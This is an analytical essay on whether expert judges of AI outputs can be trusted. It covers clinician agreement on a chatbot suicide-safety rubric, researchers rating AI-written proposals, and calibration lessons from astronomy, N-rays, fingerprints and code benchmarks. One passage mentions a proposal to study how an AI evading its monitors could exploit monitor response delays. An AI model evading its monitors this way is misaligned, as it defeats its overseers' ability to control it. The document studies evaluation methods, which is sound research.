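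Another feature of the form could have inflated the result. If a clinician saw no sign of suicide risk, the software marked all five dimensions "Not Relevant". Three clinicians who agreed on that one point would therefore appear to agree five times. About 12% of the ratings were automatic. Bentley and colleagues recalculated alpha to allow for these ratings, and separately to account for the order of the categories. The results were between 0.76 and 0.81, so the automatic ratings don't explain the high agreement.

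When two clinicians disagreed, the most common combination was "Best Practice" from one and "High Potential for Harm" from the other, at 27.5% of disagreeing pairs. The scoring rule probably explains this, because overlooking one serious failing can move a clinician's rating from the worst category to the best. Agreement also depended on the chatbot. Alpha was 0.81 for conversations with GPT-4o and 0.72 for those with GPT-5, and during practice the researchers had noticed that clinicians were less consistent about chatbots with longer, more complicated answers. Jafari and colleagues likewise found that the psychiatrists disagreed most about boundaries when reading GPT-5's replies. Evaluators who have shown that judges agree about one model should therefore check agreement again when the next one comes out.

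### A shared standard or a stipulated one

Psychiatrists A and C disagreed about how bad it is if a chatbot never reminds the user that it is an AI. VERA-MH's developers settled that question in their rubric by classing the omission as "Suboptimal but Low Potential for Harm". A clinician who thinks the reminder is essential and one who thinks it is pointless can both notice that it is missing, tick the same item and produce the same rating. Alpha for the boundaries dimension was 0.74. Some of this is agreement by stipulation, meaning that judges agree because someone has already settled the disputed question for them.

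Stipulation can be reasonable. An evaluation needs some rule, and VERA-MH's developers based theirs on research, clinical guidelines and advice from outside experts and people who had experienced suicidal thoughts. Parts of the rubric rest on evidence. For example, Bentley and colleagues report that asking people directly about suicide does not cause or worsen suicidal thoughts. A clinician who marks a chatbot down for asking, fearing that the question could plant the idea, is making a factual mistake, and a rubric that corrects it improves the verdict. The rating for a missing reminder looks more like a choice between defensible views. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that no universal guidelines yet exist on what chatbots must do when a user may be suicidal.

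The researchers also selected clinicians for agreement. Six counsellors and therapists began the training, and the four whose ratings came closest to a psychologist's reference ratings joined two psychologists in the main study. The other two may have misapplied the rubric, or they may have thought parts of it wrong. Selecting for agreement removes both kinds of judge. The researchers also gave the remaining clinicians general feedback after each batch of conversations. Selection and feedback are sensible ways to train people to use a form, but they make the alpha of 0.77 a poor guide to how much clinicians in general would agree.

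It does show that trained clinicians can apply VERA-MH fairly consistently. To find out whether the rubric expresses a standard that clinicians already share, researchers could ask people from several employers to rank the conversations by safety before seeing the form. If their rankings mostly matched the form's ratings, the rubric would reflect something that the profession largely agrees on. Researchers could also ask clinicians whether they accepted the rating their completed form produced. If A and C ticked the same items, but A thought the resulting rating was too harsh and C thought it was too lenient, their agreement would be due to the form.

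### Researchers who argued it out

In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten AI safety researchers argued about the particular outputs under test and then revised their scores, which the judges in the two clinical studies did not do. The researchers had between six months and four years of experience. They judged 135 proposals for research projects, written by the AI model Claude Opus 4.6, with three proposals for each of 45 questions. One proposal was to test whether an AI system trying to evade its monitors could learn anything useful from side effects such as delays in the monitors' responses.

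Four researchers worked on each set of three proposals. They first scored the proposals alone, from 1 to 5, and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements with their partners and revised their answers. Baig and colleagues calculated how often researchers from different pairs preferred the same proposal of any two, leaving out ties. Guessing would produce 50% agreement. Comparing across pairs is a good guard against the conformity that Jafari and colleagues worried about, because giving way to a partner does nothing to bring either researcher closer to the other pair.

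| Confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All preferences | 53% | 49% |

Baig and colleagues describe the result as an increase in agreement from 53% to 68%. This compares all preferences before discussion with only the strongly confident ones after it. Across all preferences, agreement went from 53% to 49%, which is probably no real change. The 68% comes from 65 of the 353 comparisons made after discussion.

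Discussion may still have helped where researchers were confident, since agreement rose from 59% to 68% in those cases. Averaging the two partners' original scores gave only 57%, so Baig and colleagues conclude that the conversations added something the scores alone did not contain. But there were only 76 comparisons before discussion and 65 after it, so each percentage has a margin of error of about 11 points, even if we treat every comparison as independent. In a breakdown of 58 comparisons by person, one researcher supplied 30 and improved by only about two points, while the other six supplied between two and eight each.

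The researchers could also revise their confidence, so the set of preferences they rated strong was different after discussion. They may have learned which of their opinions other people were likely to share without changing many of them. Agreement on weak and medium preferences fell after discussion, which would fit this explanation but could also be chance.

### Setting disputed cases aside

The final benchmark reaches 77% agreement through further selection. It includes only pairs of proposals where one researcher was strongly confident about both and scored them at least two points apart, and no proposal appears in more than ten pairs. These criteria left 92 pairs, drawn from 50 of the 135 proposals. A single researcher supplied about 40% of the preferred answers.

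Many of the pairs combine proposals written for different questions, so often no researcher outside the discussion had scored both. In those cases, Baig and colleagues compared one researcher's score for one proposal with another researcher's score for the other. They found 83% agreement on the 50 of the 92 pairs for which at least one outside researcher had scored both proposals. The estimate also depends on which pairs they dropped to enforce the limit of ten. When they dropped pairs at random instead, agreement ranged from 70% to 82%.

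This selection isn't circular, because the filters use a researcher's own confidence and scores, not whether others agreed. The higher figure therefore shows that researchers can tell, to some extent, which of their preferences their colleagues share. The instructions encouraged them to consider this, because they called for preferences that an experienced researcher in the area would agree with. The 92 pairs are useful for testing whether an AI model has learned the judgements that researchers share.

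But the filters don't resolve disputes, so the 77% is not the rate at which AI safety researchers agree about which projects are worth doing. When proposals answered the same question and only ties were removed, the researchers agreed about half the time, as they would by chance. An evaluator could raise agreement about poetry in the same way, by keeping only pairs of poets as unequal as Milton and Ogilby.

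Low agreement also makes a tie weak evidence that two sources are equally good, because judges who cannot tell good proposals from bad ones will produce a tie between almost any two sources. In a separate comparison, without discussion or confidence ratings, researchers preferred the AI's proposals to human-written ones about half the time. The judges also agreed with each other only about half the time, and Baig and colleagues attribute the result mostly to noise.

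### What the experts disagreed about

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions, then had an AI model summarise 129 disagreements and assign each a main cause. The table combines these causes with those from the two clinical studies and lists what would be needed to remove each.

| Cause of disagreement | Where it appeared | Possible remedy | Remediable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge misread the output | Baig and colleagues, 17% | Rereading | Yes |
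| Both judges found the text confusing | Baig and colleagues, 6% | Clearer text | Yes |
| It was unclear how far a proposal answered the question | Baig and colleagues, 5% | Clearer instructions | Yes |
| One judge did not know of earlier work | Baig and colleagues, 9% | Supplying the work | Yes |
| Judges expected different results, such as how well a technique would work | Baig and colleagues, 23% | Running the experiment | Yes, in principle |
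| Judges gave different weights to importance, tractability and novelty | Baig and colleagues, 21% | An agreed purpose that fixes the weights | Sometimes |
| Other causes | Baig and colleagues, 19% | Unknown | Unknown |
| Judges imagined different users | Jafari and colleagues | Describing the user or showing more of the conversation | Yes |
| One score on the rubric combined two requirements | Jafari and colleagues | Separate items | Yes |
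| Judges differed over whether a chatbot must always say that it is an AI | Jafari and colleagues | Measuring the effects of reminders | Partly |
| One judge may have overlooked an item | Bentley and colleagues | A second look at conflicting answers | Yes |

The entry about imagined users comes from psychiatrist B, who pointed out that the same reply might suit one patient and harm another. Each judge has to picture the person receiving it, B added, and two psychiatrists who picture different people can give different scores without disagreeing about anything. Showing them a longer conversation would help, though the developer of a general-purpose chatbot would still have to decide which users to include in the test.

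In the study of research proposals, 37% of the disagreements had causes that better reading, clearer writing or more information could remove. Another 23% were about predictions, such as whether a technique will still work in a new setting. An experiment would settle these disagreements but discussion may not, which may be one reason why discussion did so little for agreement overall. The percentages are rough, because the AI model had to choose one main cause for each disagreement and the causes overlap. For instance, someone who seems to care less about tractability may instead expect the project to be easier.

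Faultless disagreement most likely comes from experts giving different weights to the same criteria. In one discussion, a researcher preferred a proposal because it was a simple first step that later work could build on. The other researcher thought it lacked novelty and preferred a different one. After they had talked and understood each other's reasons, the first researcher rated the two proposals as equal but still listed the simple one first, and the second did not change their ranking. The purpose of an evaluation can still rule out some weightings. These proposals were meant for a programme in which two people work for four months, so ignoring feasibility would be a mistake.

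Psychiatrists A, B and C never had a recorded argument of this kind, so nobody knows how much of their disagreement each of these causes would explain. Researchers could bring A and C together over the replies they scored most differently, ask each to point out what the other had missed, and let them rescore. The researchers could then compare the new scores with those of psychiatrists who took no part in the discussion. If A and C each moved closer to those psychiatrists, some of the original disagreement was error. If A and C understood each other perfectly and still gave the same scores, a disagreement on principle would be more plausible.

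## How have other fields tested judges against an independent standard?

If psychiatrists A and C discussed their scores and moved them closer to their colleagues' scores, we still wouldn't know whether any of the psychiatrists can recognise a dangerous reply. Astronomers, physicists and forensic scientists have had the same problem with people who timed stars, watched faint lights or compared fingerprints. Some found ways to test those people against something other than another opinion.

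### Timing a star

Eighteenth-century astronomers timed a star by watching it drift across a thin wire in the telescope's eyepiece while listening to a clock. They estimated the moment of crossing to a tenth of a second by comparing the star's distance from the wire at the beats just before and after it crossed. In 1795 Nevil Maskelyne, the Astronomer Royal at Greenwich, noticed that his assistant David Kinnebrook was recording later times than he was. The gap grew to about 0.8 seconds, and Maskelyne dismissed him. The sky turns through 15 seconds of arc in each second of time, so the gap could shift a star's recorded position by 12 seconds of arc, a serious error.

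Maskelyne assumed that his own times were the right ones. About twenty years later the German astronomer Friedrich Bessel read about the affair and compared his own times with those of other experienced observers. These differed too, in some cases by more than a second, and nobody could blame that on a careless assistant. Astronomers began to measure the difference between each pair of observers, which they called the personal equation, and to subtract it from their results.

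This does not show which of the two observers is right, or whether either is, and a correction for rater severity has the same limitation. In the later nineteenth century, astronomers therefore built machines that moved an artificial star, a point of light, across the wire and electrically recorded the true moment of crossing. They could then measure an observer's error against a known time instead of a colleague's timing.

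Other inventions left the observer less to judge. With the impersonal micrometer, for example, the observer only had to keep a moving wire on the star while the instrument recorded the wire's position. This made the timings roughly twice as accurate.

If an observer is always 0.8 seconds late, astronomers can measure the delay and correct for it, which makes the observer as useful as a punctual one. But these delays, called personal equations, drifted over the years, so astronomers had to keep measuring them. Observers also tended to record faint stars later than bright ones, so a test with a bright artificial star gave the wrong correction for a faint real one.

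### The missing prism

In 1903 René Blondlot, a respected physicist at Nancy, announced a new kind of radiation and named it N-rays after the city. His evidence was that a faint spark or a dimly glowing screen looked slightly brighter to observers in a dark room when the rays fell on it. Dozens of scientists, most of them French, soon reported the same effect. Others saw nothing, and Blondlot's supporters replied that seeing the effect took practice.

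The American physicist Robert Wood visited Nancy in 1904 and described what he found in a letter to *Nature*. Blondlot was using an aluminium prism to spread N-rays into a spectrum, and he noted the positions where a glowing strip brightened. Wood secretly removed the prism in the dark, and the readings continued as before. In another demonstration, a steel file that supposedly gave off N-rays helped an observer to see a dim clock face. Wood secretly swapped the file for a piece of wood of the same shape, and the observer still reported the improvement.

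Wood tested the N-ray observers by secretly removing the prism that was supposed to bend the rays. If the prism had been bending them, the readings would have changed. They stayed the same, so they had some other source, most likely the observers' expectations, and Wood could show this without knowing whether N-rays existed. An evaluator who doesn't know the right answers can test judges in the same way, by secretly removing whatever they say they are responding to. If red-teamers still report that a new safety filter makes a model more cautious after somebody has secretly switched the filter off, their reports are not evidence about the filter.

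The test is better at exposing a failure than at confirming a success. If the readings had changed, that would have shown only that the observers were responding to the prism in some way. Hiding information also removes only the errors that the information causes. The Greenwich schoolboys who drew canals did not know what anyone expected, and the experimenters caught their mistake because they knew what was in the picture. A few tricks by one sceptical visitor are also a limited experiment. A French journal later proposed a fairer one, in which Blondlot would have to distinguish between two identical sealed boxes, one containing tempered steel and the other lead. He declined, saying the phenomena were too delicate.

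### How thermometers came to correct the senses

Astronomers could build an artificial star because they already had good clocks. The first people to measure temperature had nothing comparable, and the philosopher Hasok Chang describes how they managed in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). Their earliest instruments were tubes with no numbered scale, in which air or liquid rose and fell. People accepted these instruments because the level mostly rose when things felt hotter, and would have rejected one whose level fell on days that everyone found sweltering.

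Once people trusted the thermometer, they used it to correct the sense of touch they had first checked it against. If someone keeps one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both into a bowl of lukewarm water, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second, but the thermometer gives one reading. It was reasonable to believe the thermometer because it agreed with sensation in the clear cases, whereas here the two hands contradicted each other. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. Investigators start from a standard they know to be imperfect and use it to build a better one, which then corrects the first.

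Scientists later preferred air thermometers because their readings agreed best with one another. In the 1840s, the French physicist Victor Regnault found that mercury thermometers disagreed at high temperatures if they were made with different kinds of glass.

Judges of AI outputs can use Chang's procedure if they have a second way to measure the property they are judging. Clinicians would rightly reject a measure of harm that ranked an obviously appalling chatbot reply above a good one. A measure that got the obvious cases right might then show that a warm tone misleads clinicians in the others. But it could do this only if it responded to harm independently of their judgements, as air expands when heated whether or not anyone feels warm. A device that copied people's reports of temperature would also have copied their mistake with the two hands.

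### Fingerprints and the black box

Fingerprint examiners compare a latent print, the often smudged or partial mark left at a crime scene, with a clear print from a known finger. They decide by eye whether the two are similar enough to be from the same finger, without a fixed numerical rule. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit testified that the unit's error rate was one in 11 million, because it had made 11 million identifications in 11 years and knew of one mistake. In a 2016 report on forensic science, PCAST, the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, pointed out that this assumes every mistake had been discovered.

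After the 2004 bombing of commuter trains in Madrid, an FBI examiner was "100 percent certain" that a fingerprint belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a man in Oregon who had nothing to do with the attack. The examiner had marked seven features in the latent print, then reinterpreted five of them after seeing Mayfield's.

PCAST distinguished between two kinds of method. When a laboratory can specify every step precisely enough for a machine to carry it out, researchers can test each step separately. When the steps depend on judgement, nobody can inspect them, so researchers have to treat the examiner as a black box. They give many examiners many pairs of prints, whose origin the researchers know and the examiners don't, and count the wrong answers. PCAST held that nothing could replace such a test, because long experience, certificates (which pseudosciences also have) and professional consensus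 don't show how often examiners are wrong. The test doesn't require examiners to explain their verdicts. *Explosive detection canines in the field* applies the same design to sniffer dogs and their handlers.

The FBI (2016) objected that PCAST had invented its own criteria and never said how many studies would be enough. The NDAA (2016), responding for American prosecutors, denied that comparing fingerprints belongs to metrology, the science of measurement. PCAST (2017) replied in an addendum that none of its critics had suggested another way to find out how often examiners are right.

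That seems enough to answer the prosecutors, because two prints either came from the same finger or did not, whatever the discipline is called. The FBI's complaint is stronger, because requiring two well-designed studies rather than one is a convention. PCAST accepted fingerprint comparison because it had found two such studies, and held back on firearms because it had found only one.

PCAST also limited its demand, allowing that experience may qualify a surgeon to say whether a colleague acted appropriately in the operating theatre. But it denied that experience can establish how often different sources leave similar marks. A clinician who calls an AI output "unsafe" is making both kinds of judgement, one about what is acceptable and one about how often harm follows.

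### What the examiners got wrong

Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues ran the larger of the two studies, *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (2011). They recruited 169 examiners, half of whom had at least ten years' experience, and gave each about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744. In 520 of the pool's pairs, both prints came from the same finger. The other 224 pairs contained similar-looking prints from different fingers, which the researchers found by searching a database of more than 58 million people. Each examiner first decided whether the latent print was usable, then saw the second print and answered "same finger", "different fingers" or "inconclusive". They could not go back.

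Examiners made six false identifications in 4,083 comparisons of usable prints from different fingers, or about 0.15%. They missed true matches much more often, wrongly answering "different fingers" in 7.5% of comparisons of prints from the same finger, and 85% of examiners made this error at least once.

No two fingerprint examiners made the same false identification, so a second examiner who did not know the first one's answer would probably have caught each of them. But many examiners wrongly excluded the same matching pairs, for example when a twisting finger had made the ridges appear to run another way. If these errors had been independent, two examiners would both have missed the same match about 0.3% of the time. Ulery and colleagues put the actual figure at 0.85%. Researchers can measure this kind of shared error when they know the correct answers, but not from agreement statistics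 alone.

The other study PCAST relied on came from the Miami-Dade police and found a much higher error rate, with 42 false identifications in 995 conclusive comparisons, or 4.2%. The researchers suspected that 35 of these were clerical slips, and without them the rate would be 0.7%. PCAST counted them anyway, because researchers who may discard errors after seeing them can reach almost any figure. Allowing for chance, it concluded that the true rate could be as high as 1 in 306 based on the first study and 1 in 18 based on the second.

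A somewhat smaller follow-up, *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025), tested 156 examiners on prints from a newer and bigger FBI database. *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025* (To and Cuellar, 2026) reports that each examiner was assigned 20 pairs from the same finger and 80 from different fingers, and was not told the proportion. The last column of the table divides the first percentage by the second.

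| Examiner's answer | Prints from the same finger | Prints from different fingers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same finger | 62.6% | 0.2% | About 300 to 1 |
| Different fingers | 4.2% | 69.8% | About 1 to 17 |
| Inconclusive | 17.5% | 12.9% | 1.4 to 1 |
| Latent print unusable | 15.8% | 17.2% | 0.9 to 1 |

The ratio measures how strongly an answer supports the claim that one finger made both prints. An identification is strong evidence, but the chance that it is correct also depends on how common true matches are. If only one pair in a hundred came from the same finger, about a quarter of the identifications would be wrong. The 0.2% average is also unreliable, because one participant made most of the false identifications.

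### What to do with "inconclusive"

PCAST imagined a method that, in 1,000 tests, gave 990 inconclusive answers, ten false identifications and no correct answers. Its error rate is 1% if the calculation includes inconclusive answers and 100% if it excludes them. PCAST preferred to exclude them, because a jury usually hears only definite answers.

Leaving out inconclusive answers makes little difference to the rate of false identifications in the 2011 study, which rises from 1 in 681 to 1 in 604. It matters more for missed matches. *A Bayesian approach for the analysis of error rate studies* (2019) reports that 31.1% of answers for usable prints were inconclusive when the finger was the same, and 11.1% when it was different. Leaving these out raises the rate of missed matches from 7.5% to about 10.9%. PCAST seems to have made a mistake when it reported that examiners correctly matched 92.5%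 of the same-finger pairs. That figure is what remains after subtracting only the 7.5% of false exclusions, so every inconclusive answer is counted as a match. Subtracting the inconclusive answers too gives the correct figure, about 61%.

Handwriting researchers have had the same dispute over how to count inconclusive answers. Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, calculated that excluding these answers would raise one study's false positive rate from 3.1% to 3.6%, and accused the study's researchers of in effect counting them as correct. Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022) responded in *Reply to Kukucka* that they had counted inconclusive answers as neither errors nor successes, and had also reported the rate that excludes them.

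Swofford, Lund and colleagues (2024), in *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science*, argue that no single error rate is enough. An examiner who always answered "inconclusive" would never make an error but would be useless. They recommend publishing how often examiners gave each answer for each kind of pair, so that readers can calculate the rate they need. Safety evaluators who allow a "borderline" category could do the same.

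Some critics would also count an inconclusive answer as a mistake if most other examiners reached a conclusion on the same prints. Swofford and colleagues object that this measures agreement with other examiners rather than accuracy. Ulery and colleagues concede that no one knows for certain whether a smudged print contains enough information to support a conclusion, and that the collective judgement of experts is the best guide available.

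Examiners in the 2011 study differed in how often they reached a definite conclusion, from 15% to 64% of the same-finger pairs. Hicklin, Ulery and colleagues (2020), in *Why do latent fingerprint examiners differ in their conclusions?*, explain such differences partly by personal thresholds, which researchers can measure much as Bessel measured delays. But a threshold is not simply an error. As Rudner argued about scientists in general, how much evidence to demand depends on which mistake one would rather avoid, and fingerprint examiners work in a culture where false identifications are the most feared mistake. So although researchers know which finger left every print, they have no independent standard for how much evidence an examiner should demand before reaching a conclusion.

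### Who takes the test

Khan and Carriquiry (2022), in *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies*, doubt that the published error rates apply to examiners in general, because nearly all the data come from volunteers. A prominent firearms study also accepted only members of a professional association who worked in accredited public laboratories. Of 60 firearms experts whose CVs Khan and Carriquiry found in legal records, only 38% were both current members and public employees.

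Participants also leave many comparisons unanswered. *Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies* (Khan and Carriquiry, 2023) found signs that the people who make the most errors leave the most gaps, and reanalysed a palm-print study with a model that allows for this. The estimated error rate rose from the reported 0.4% to at least 8.4%, and to more than 28% when inconclusive answers were also counted as missing. These estimates depend heavily on the model's assumptions about the missing answers, so they are better evidence of how uncertain the 0.4% is than of the true rate.

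Another worry is that examiners have no standard procedure. In *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity*, Quigley-McBride and Blackall (2025) accept that examiners can be very accurate, but argue that the studies measured an unknown mixture of personal strategies, so nobody can tell which method produced the accuracy. Similarly, if a panel of clinicians passed a test while each interpreted the rubric in their own way, the result would be good evidence about those clinicians but much weaker evidence about the next panel to use the rubric.

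### When experience teaches

In a 2009 paper, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein described when an expert's intuition deserves trust. They began with opposing views. Klein had studied fire commanders who correctly sensed that a building was about to collapse, while Kahneman had studied confident professionals whose predictions were barely better than guesses. They agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to contain cues that predict outcomes, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether either condition holds.

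An anaesthetist, who sees within minutes how a patient responds, meets both conditions. A stock picker gets plenty of feedback, but prices contain few regularities to learn. Fingerprint ridges are regular enough, but in casework nobody tells examiners which of their answers were right, and PCAST concluded that they therefore cannot readily learn from their mistakes.

The 2011 study fits this diagnosis. About 65% of the examiners said they were unaware of having wrongly excluded anyone since their training, yet most of them did so during the test. Examiners with more years of experience were no more accurate. But casework feedback cannot be the only source of skill, because 37 fingerprint experts did much better than 37 novices in an Australian study that PCAST describes. Examiners may learn mostly during training, when teachers can use prints from known sources.

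Clinicians who rate chatbot replies are in a weaker position than the examiners. They get slow, incomplete feedback from their own patients, but they almost never find out what a chatbot's user did next. Their ratings may still be right, but twenty years in practice is not by itself much reason to believe them.

### The experimenter's regress

Every method so far relies at some point on something already known, such as the time on a clock or the source of a print. Harry Collins doubted that scientists investigating something new have anything like this to rely on. To know whether a result is correct, they need to know that the apparatus works, but they can only know that by checking whether it gives correct results.

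Collins's main example began in the late 1960s, when the American physicist Joseph Weber reported that large aluminium bars in his laboratory were picking up gravitational waves. Other physicists built detectors and found nothing. To know whether their detectors or Weber's were faulty, physicists had to know whether the waves were there, which was what the detectors were meant to establish. Collins argued that careers and social interests, and not the facts alone, broke this circle, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he did not conclude from this that the outcome was arbitrary.

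Allan Franklin replied that physicists had good reasons for siding against Weber, chiefly calibration. Weber's critics fed pulses of known energy into their detectors, and their method of analysis picked out these pulses far better than his did. Weber answered that real gravitational waves might have a different shape from the pulses. Collins thought this confirmed his view, because someone has to judge that the substitute signal resembles the real one, and no instrument can make that judgement.

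Collins is right that calibration always involves this step, and the Stanford Encyclopedia is right that Franklin never shows that reasoned judgement guarantees a result based only on the facts. But the step raises a narrower question than the original one. Physicists who disagreed about whether gravitational waves had reached Maryland could still vary the shape of the test pulses and see which shapes each analysis missed.

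Some tests avoid the circle because, like Wood's removal of the prism, they require no knowledge of the right answer. Weber once announced that his detector and one in another laboratory had registered pulses at the same moments. But the two laboratories had recorded their times in different zones, so the pulses were actually four hours apart. Whatever gravitational waves are like, a method that finds coincidences in such data is detecting something else.

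The regress is also much less threatening where people can make the answer themselves. Ulery and colleagues knew which finger had left each print because they had collected the prints under controlled conditions. Similarly, in 2010 a few members of LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory, secretly added a false signal to its data. Their colleagues found it and drafted a paper about it before learning that it was false. The test gave physicists more reason to believe the same team when it announced a real detection in 2016, though it did not prove that gravitational waves exist.

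### Calibrating a judge

An evaluator must meet several conditions to calibrate a judge like an instrument, and these fields learned most of them from their own mistakes.

- The known answers must come from somewhere other than the kind of judgement under test. One study of bitemarks that PCAST reviewed checked dental experts' opinions against the verdicts in the court cases, which may have depended on dental experts.
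- Neither the judges nor anyone they deal with should know the answers. In many laboratories a second examiner checks an identification already knowing that the first one made it, which invites agreement. Ideally the judges should not know which cases are tests. Ulery and colleagues thought so too but found it impractical.
- Test cases should be as difficult and as varied as real ones, and should include some with no right option to choose. In some firearms studies the correct gun was always among those on offer, so examiners only had to pick the closest. PCAST found that such studies had understated errors more than a hundredfold.
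- The test should cover the whole process. CSAFE (2025), an American centre for forensic statistics, reports a test in which examiners made no false identifications but found no match for 41% of the prints, although the source was in the database. When the database search did return the right candidate, they missed it only twice.
- There must be enough cases. A judge who makes no errors in ten independent tests could still have an error rate of 26%, and after 100 tests without an error it could still be 3%.
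- The judge's habits must stay the same between the test and the real work. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* warns that little is known about how examiners set their thresholds in actual cases, where they may have heard about the other evidence against a suspect.

A judge who meets these conditions does not have to be very accurate. Suppose a test shows that a clinician calls 80% of dangerous replies and 20% of harmless ones "unsafe". The evaluator can then correct the clinician's verdicts on a new set of replies with a formula that epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests:

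share dangerous = (share called unsafe − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

If the clinician calls 26% of the new replies unsafe, the estimated share of dangerous replies is (0.26 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20), or 10%. The correction gives a rate for the whole set and can't be used to tell which replies are dangerous. It also quickly becomes inaccurate if the test cases were easier to judge than the new replies. If the clinician's false alarm rate on the new replies is 25% rather than 20%, the same 10% of dangerous replies will produce 30.5% "unsafe" verdicts, and the formula will give 17.5%.

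## Which independent checks exist for AI outputs, and is an AI judge one of them?

An evaluator can correct a clinician's verdicts only after testing the clinician on replies whose danger is already known, and nobody has a large collection of such replies. Evaluators can check some other AI outputs against a program, a confirmed diagnosis or a measurement, though these checks usually answer a narrower question than the one people care about. Where no such check exists, developers often use AI judges. These are fast and cheap, but most of the evidence for their accuracy is that they agree with people.

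### Proofs that a program has checked

Lean is a program that checks mathematical proofs. A person or an AI model writes the theorem and its proof in Lean's formal language, and a small core program then checks whether each step follows by fixed rules. The result does not depend on who wrote the proof or how.

In November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s. The theorem concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the better-known determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. A computer can find the determinant using a number of additions and multiplications that grows only as a fixed power of the table's size. According to the theorem, this is impossible for the permanent. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) notes in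 his blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that both proofs come with versions for Lean.

Lean settles whether the proof establishes the formal statement, but people still have to judge whether that statement is the theorem they had in mind. If somebody defined the permitted calculations to allow only whole-number constants, Lean would accept a correct proof about them, but the theorem would be weaker than VP ≠ VNP, which allows other constants. Some of Lean's conventions also surprise newcomers. In its natural-number arithmetic, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0.

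This judgement is much easier to check than the original one. A reader has to compare the definitions and the final statement with the standard ones, but can skip the proof. Anyone who finds a discrepancy can point to the line that contains it. Mathematicians can also test a definition by using it to prove something familiar, such as that the determinant is easy to calculate. If two teams have formalised the same theorem separately, someone can try to prove in Lean that their statements are equivalent.

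No proof checker can settle whether the theorem matters. In *VP ≠ VNP*, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026) called it "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year." Other specialists can disagree, and later work may show how useful the theorem is.

### Diagnoses with a known answer

*Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) tested an AI system, MAI-DxO, on simulated medical cases. The system and a group of general physicians each asked questions and ordered tests before giving a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, while the physicians were right 36% of the time, even though they could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

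Scoring the system by its agreement with these physicians would have been very misleading. They were wrong about most of the hard cases, so a system that gave the right diagnosis would often have disagreed with them. The comparison was possible only because each case already had an answer that did not depend on them.

Somebody still has to decide whether a diagnosis matches the known one. If the known diagnosis is a particular infection of the heart muscle and the system answers "inflammation of the heart muscle", it is partly right, and the scorer needs a rule for how much detail to require. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), by Microsoft researchers, describes an earlier version of this test in which an AI judge did the matching with a rubric written by physicians. This is a fairly safe job for an AI judge, because a second reader can compare the two diagnoses and see whether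 the match was reasonable.

The choice of cases limits what the scores show. Journals publish hard cases because they are instructive and end with a definite answer. A system could do very well on them and still order alarming tests for the many patients who have nothing seriously wrong. Similarly, the firearms studies that always included the right gun could not show how often examiners would match a wrong one when the right one was absent. A correct diagnosis also doesn't show that the tests were worth their cost and discomfort, which depends partly on how one weighs those against the risk of missing something.

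### Code that passes its tests

Programmers often write tests that run software and compare what it does with what it should do. Benchmarks use these tests to score AI agents on real problems from open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. Each project's maintainers decide which changes to accept.

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, has compared automatic tests with human review. *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025) tested an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from large open-source projects. The agent's code passed the projects' tests on 38% of the tasks, but reviewers found none of it ready to accept as it stood. Common faults were missing tests, poor documentation and untidy code. In a later study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), project maintainers reviewed AI-written solutions to problems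 from a popular benchmark. They would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that had passed the automatic tests. These agents were much weaker than the best current ones, so the rates have probably changed.

Tests and maintainers both measure quality imperfectly. A maintainer who finds that a change breaks another feature has found a defect that the tests missed, and can add a test for it. One who dislikes the variable names may be enforcing a convention that another project doesn't have. The maintainers in the second study also rejected some human-written solutions that their projects had accepted, which METR had to allow for. The gap between tests and maintainers therefore reflects real defects, local standards and some inconsistency, and only the defects make the code work less well.

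### Research judgement measured by results

An experienced researcher is supposed to have "taste", a sense of which problems and experiments are worth the effort. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured part of this ability by how well the chosen experiments turned out. They wrote eight new machine-learning problems, such as selecting training data and making models resist hostile prompts, and kept the details secret so that nobody could train a model on them.

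The person or model under test, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words. A separate AI agent, the same for every Researcher, writes the code, runs it and reports the score. The Researcher then plans the next experiment. This continues for up to 40 hours of computing time on one H100 AI processor, or 120 hours of elapsed time. The final score comes from test data that the Researcher never sees. Because the Researcher does no coding, a model cannot beat people by being a better programmer.

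Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, assigned at least two to each problem and used the best human attempt as the standard. They then calculated

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needed to reach a score / computing time the model needed to reach the same score

If the expert's best result took 40 hours and a model matched it after 20, the model's multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282 with this model and $9,123 with an expert, mostly because of the expert's salary.

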